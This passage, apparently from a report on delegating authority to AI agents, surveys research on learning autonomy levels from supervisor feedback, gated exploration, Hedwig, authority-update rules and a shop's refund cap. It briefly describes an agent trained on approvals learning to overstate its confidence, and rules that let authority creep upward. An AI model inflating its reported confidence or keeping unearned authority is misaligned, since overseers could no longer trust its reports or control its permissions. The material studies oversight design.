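In another example, a robot asks a person about an object that may be a mine and gets no answer. Kaa can respond by giving the robot more autonomy. The longer the silence lasts, the less likely an answer seems, so acting alone looks better compared with waiting. But the robot is no better at recognising mines than when it asked. The person may also be silent because they are studying the picture, in which case their answer would be especially useful.

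An agent that gets no answer can be right to act anyway when waiting is dangerous, as it may be for a distant spacecraft. Otherwise, it should do something safer, such as marking the spot and going around it, or asking someone else. The shop follows this principle by making no payment until staff answer.

### Competence-aware systems

Kaa depends on people to say how valuable each outcome is. The competence-aware system that Basich and colleagues designed instead learns how much autonomy to use from the way a human supervisor responds to it. It combines three models:

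- The domain model describes the task. It contains the possible states, including a start and a goal, the actions, the cost of each action, and the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′.
- The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy, the profile κ(*s*, *a*) of levels allowed for each action in each state, and the cost of working at each level.
- The human feedback model contains the signals a supervisor can give, which are approval, disapproval, override and no response. It also contains the agent's estimate λ of how likely each signal is, the cost to the supervisor, and an estimate τ of what happens when the supervisor takes over.

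The agent looks for the plan that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. Each step of the plan specifies an action and a level, and the profile must allow that level. At level 0, the supervisor does the work, so the next state depends on τ. At level 1, the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is

λ(approval) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ(disapproval) × [*s* = *s*′]

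where the bracket equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. In other words, the agent acts if the supervisor approves and stays where it is if not. At level 2, *T* applies unless the supervisor overrides the agent, in which case τ applies. At level 3, only *T* matters.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. The penalty is 5 if a person opens the door, 2 if the robot asks permission and 1 if the robot opens the door itself. (These numbers are invented too.) If the person approves with probability *p* and otherwise opens the door themselves, the average penalty for asking is 2 + *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 7 − 4*p*. Asking therefore has a lower average penalty than handing over the door straight away only if *p* is above 50%, so a robot that expects a refusal should hand over without asking.

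Basich and colleagues define the system's competence as the level that would cost least if the agent knew exactly how its supervisor responds:

χ(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* that minimises *q*(*s*, *a*, *l*; λᴴ)

Here *q* is the expected cost of taking the action at that level and then continuing to the goal, λᴴ is the supervisor's true pattern of feedback, and *s* includes the level the agent has just used. The resulting level is usually the highest the supervisor allows. It can be lower, because an agent that its supervisor constantly overrides may have a higher expected cost than one that asks first. A system is "level-optimal" if it works at its competence in every state.

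Basich and colleagues say their definition of competence describes the agent and the supervisor together, not the agent's underlying ability. It therefore differs from competence as the ability to do a task reliably.

### Trying a new level only with consent

An agent can't learn how its supervisor responds at a level of autonomy it has never used, so it has to experiment. Unrestricted experiments could be dangerous, since the agent might try driving unsupervised. Basich and colleagues therefore use gated exploration, in which the agent must get a person's permission before it tries a level that its profile doesn't allow.

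The agent considers only levels next to its current one and prefers those with a lower expected cost, *q*. It chooses a level with probability proportional to *e*^(−*q*), so it is about seven times as likely to choose a level with an expected cost of 3 as one with an expected cost of 5. If the person consents, the profile expands to include the new level.

A very strict starting profile may prevent the agent from reaching the best level of autonomy, while a very loose one allows dangerous actions and slows learning because the agent has more plans to consider. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

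They prove that such a system will eventually become level-optimal, whatever it first believes about its supervisor, under these conditions:

1. The supervisor is consistent, so identical questions almost always get the same answer.
2. The supervisor's pattern of feedback depends only on the current situation and does not change over time.
3. The agent keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
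4. The agent can reach its least-cost level by moving between neighbouring levels that the supervisor would allow.

The first step of the proof is that, with unlimited feedback, the agent's estimates approach the supervisor's true pattern, so the agent can identify the optimal level. The second is that the agent eventually reaches the optimal level, because it always has some chance of trying a neighbouring one.

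The fourth condition could fail at the shop. Staff might be willing to let the agent pay small refunds alone but have nobody free to watch it, which would block the route from level 1 to level 3 through level 2. The designer could fix this by treating levels 1 and 3 as neighbours, which the theory permits. A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes only the long run, so the designer can't use it to predict how many cases the agent will need or how many mistakes it will make on the way.

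### The simulated robots

Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulated experiments, averaging ten trials of each. In two of them, a robot delivered packages on a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. At first, the robot had to ask permission or hand over to a person at these obstacles, but it could act alone everywhere else. It could see a door's colour, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so it had to learn from feedback which doors it could open.

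When the robot made the same delivery every time, it stopped asking for approval by the 100th episode, where an episode is one delivery:

| Share of actions | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human does it | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Human approves first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Human watches | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

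By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was using the least-cost level in nearly all the states it could still reach. Across all states the figure was about 90%, because the robot had stopped visiting some places before learning how to behave there. When the deliveries varied, the robot got close to 100% across the whole campus after about 375 signals and 450 episodes.

In the third experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could ask permission and wait before entering the lane, but once there it couldn't safely stop for an answer, so the starting profile allowed only human control or human supervision. The car reached nearly 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, even though the experiment limited how far it could generalise from one situation to another.

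The shop needs 299 error-free cases for a single task class, whereas the robot learned to handle a whole campus from about 375 signals. The robots needed less evidence for each situation because they were learning what a supervisor would say, not showing that their error rates were below 1%. The supervisors were also simulated and gave consistent answers. Level-optimality measures how well the system matches its supervisor's preferences, so a high score wouldn't show that the supervisor was right.

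The design also can't detect a later decline in competence. In the tested version, people give feedback only at levels 1 and 2, so an agent that settles at level 3 stops learning from them. Basich and colleagues observed this with the car, which received no more information once it drove entirely unsupervised. If worn brakes later made passing more dangerous, the feedback model would not change. A principal using such a system would still need to randomly audit the work the agent does alone.

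### When the supervisor is wrong

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that their system is only as competent as its supervisor believes. A nervous supervisor who refuses everything will keep a capable robot at level 0. A supervisor who approves every request without reading it is more dangerous. That supervisor is perfectly consistent and never changes, so the first two conditions of the theorem hold, and the system will learn to do whatever the supervisor allows.

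Such supervisors may well be common, since Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate among its coding agent's users as a sign that review can become habitual. Gated exploration doesn't solve this, because supervisors can approve a new level of autonomy out of habit too. But requests for a new level should be rare, so a principal could send them to someone who isn't worn down by routine approvals and show that person the agent's error rate.

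Real supervisors also change their minds. Wu and colleagues found that people become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. Basich and colleagues expect a supervisor's feedback to stabilize over time if the agent's abilities stay the same, and suggest speeding this up with a training period and standard criteria for approval. That may work for a delivery robot, but a supplier can replace a language model before its users' opinions of it have stabilized.

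One way to handle change is to give older evidence less weight. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes methods that do this when choosing which language model should answer a question. But this also weakens the evidence for autonomy. If each new case reduced the weight of earlier ones by 1%, the weights would never add up to more than 100 cases. A hundred cases without a mistake support an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. However long the agent worked without a mistake, the bound would not fall below that, which is too high for large refunds.

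The same paper mentions a robotic search system that updates its oversight thresholds using feedback from a stronger verifier instead of a person. The verifier doesn't get tired, but the principal must appraise it too, to know that it is right more often than the agent it judges.

### Features the agent cannot see

Even a careful supervisor can seem erratic to an agent that lacks some of the supervisor's information. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model of the world doesn't distinguish between them. A supervisor who correctly approves the push doors and refuses the pull doors will seem to the robot to answer at random. The robot will still settle on a least-cost level of autonomy, but it may be a low one that applies to both kinds of door.

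Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, turned this problem into a source of information. If a consistent supervisor seems inconsistent, the agent is probably missing a feature that the supervisor uses. Their method looks for that feature in four steps:

1. Find a situation in which the agent has received at least 30 signals but still can't predict the response with confidence.
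2. Search the features that its sensors provide but its model doesn't use, and pick the one that correlates most strongly with the feedback.
3. Train a new model of the supervisor's feedback with that feature included, using three-quarters of the data.
4. Test it on the remaining quarter, and keep the feature only if predictions improve enough and no other situation becomes unpredictable.

For example, if a supervisor approved half of all attempts to open a door, the method might find that they approved every attempt on a light door and refused every attempt on a heavy one.

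The researchers tested this on another simulated campus, where 5% of the supervisor's signals were random. The supervisor considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors, and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling. The robot initially used none of these. They also added decoy features, so that in one building a door's colour always matched its size. With varied deliveries, the improved system found the right features and reached nearly 100% level-optimality, while the original system improved by only a few percentage points. With one repeated delivery, the original system stayed below 40% in the states it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved system.

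In the repeated delivery, though, the improved system never learned that visibility mattered, because the route included only one crosswalk. It also can't identify a feature that its sensors don't record. If the shop's staff rejected claims because of how a customer sounded on the phone, an agent that received only text could never learn the reason.

The software might instead find a substitute, such as the customer's postcode. If staff refused more claims from one district, the postcode would improve the predictions, and the software would turn a possibly unfair pattern into a rule. A person should therefore approve each new feature before it affects anyone's refund.

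### Attempts with language-model agents

*Let the Agent Do It?* cites a comparison of five commercial agents in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by a language model that they could barely inspect or control.

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present Hedwig, a coding agent that tries to learn when each developer wants to be asked. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred to check in at key milestones. Hedwig has hard constraints that learning cannot relax, such as a ban on writing to a particular folder. For other actions, it uses a statistical classifier with 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and denials, and the model's confidence. Depending on the classifier's score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and adds a line to its summary, or stops to ask. The classifier learns from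 each decision, and developers can withdraw a learned preference for one part of their code without losing the rest.

In a very small test, Hedwig and Claude Code each completed two programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. The researchers trained Hedwig on synthetic decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. Another language model judged which operations needed a check-in.

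| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed check-in is worse than an unnecessary one, which takes about two seconds. That is true of any single check-in, but unnecessary requests also add to approval fatigue.

Hedwig also learns from very little evidence. After five approvals on one file, it is less likely to ask about later changes there, but five correct cases leave an upper bound of 45% on the error rate. In the test, a developer who approved at least 90% of actions also got fewer check-ins. The average approval rate that Anthropic reports is above that threshold, but users can approve actions without reading them.

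Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule that raises authority slowly and cuts it quickly. It calculates a readiness score of

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

and divides the scale into six levels of authority. To move up a level, the agent needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the boundary. It loses authority only if its readiness falls by more than 0.10 between one reading and the next.

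Suppose readiness falls from 0.60 to 0.10 in ten steps of 0.05. The score now belongs in the lowest level, but the agent keeps the authority it had at 0.60 because no single step was large enough to trigger a cut. In 100 simulated runs, the rule responded immediately to a sudden decline, leaving authority too high for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals. When the same decline was gradual, authority was too high for 15.9 to 18.9 intervals. A rule that required three readings before changing authority in either direction reduced this to about 10.

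The flaw resembles authority creep, because the rule compares each reading only with the previous one. A better rule would also cut authority if readiness stayed below the boundary of the current level. Shihab and colleagues used synthetic scores and attached no actual permissions to the levels, so the simulation shows how the rule behaves but not whether the score could be used to detect a failing agent.

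### Who should be able to raise the level

Automatic promotion creates a further problem if the agent's own reports influence it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses what happens when training rewards an agent for getting approval and approval depends on the confidence it reports. In a simplified version, suppose the true chance of success is *p* and the agent reports *r*. Training penalises the squared error, (*r* − *p*)², but adds a bonus of 0.2*r* because confident agents get approved more often. The agent scores best by reporting *r* = *p* + 0.1, so an agent with a 60% chance of success would learn to report 70%, even without intending to deceive.

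This needn't affect an agent that isn't trained on its approvals. Hedwig adjusts only its classifier and never shows the scores to the language model. But a supplier might later use approval records as training data, so a principal should base promotion on outcomes that the agent doesn't report itself.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatically granting agents standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks if, for example, their reputation score exceeds a threshold. High-stakes permissions would adapt to risk, and software would check all permissions continuously and revoke them when necessary. Automatic revocation is easier to defend than a grant based on reputation, since an agent may have earned its reputation on different tasks. Dishonest customers could also exploit automatic grants at the shop by making small, honest claims until the software stopped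 sending their requests to staff.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It stores an autonomy level for each of an agent's skills in a file that language-model agents can't edit. A sales agent, for example, might assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. The file's history records every change to a level. Refunds above a threshold always require approval. The design doesn't specify how good or bad results should change a level, which Basich and colleagues tried to work out.

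If software raises the agent's authority by mistake, the shop can lose $300 per refund until somebody notices. Lowering it by mistake usually means only a $3 review and some delay. Software should therefore be able to reduce the agent's authority immediately but never raise it above the limit the head of finance has signed off on. It can also restore authority it has removed, up to that limit, so that brief alarms don't each create work for staff.

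The shop uses this approach for the cap on small refunds between staff checks:

```
ADJUST small-refund cap
  done by:     the guard, never the agent
  range:       25 to 100 refunds between staff checks
  lower to 25: when refund requests in the last hour exceed
               three times the usual number
  back to 100: when requests have been normal for 6 hours and
               staff have checked the latest refunds
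  record:      each change and the figures that caused it
```

During a surge, the lower cap limits the loss from an undetected flaw to $1,000 instead of $4,000. But if small refunds also tripled, the agent would reach a cap of 25 in a twelfth of the time it normally takes to reach 100. At night, it would soon stop paying and leave customers waiting until morning. Anyone could cause this deliberately by flooding the shop with false requests. Staff should therefore check what set off each reduction and adjust the trigger if most surges turn out to be harmless.
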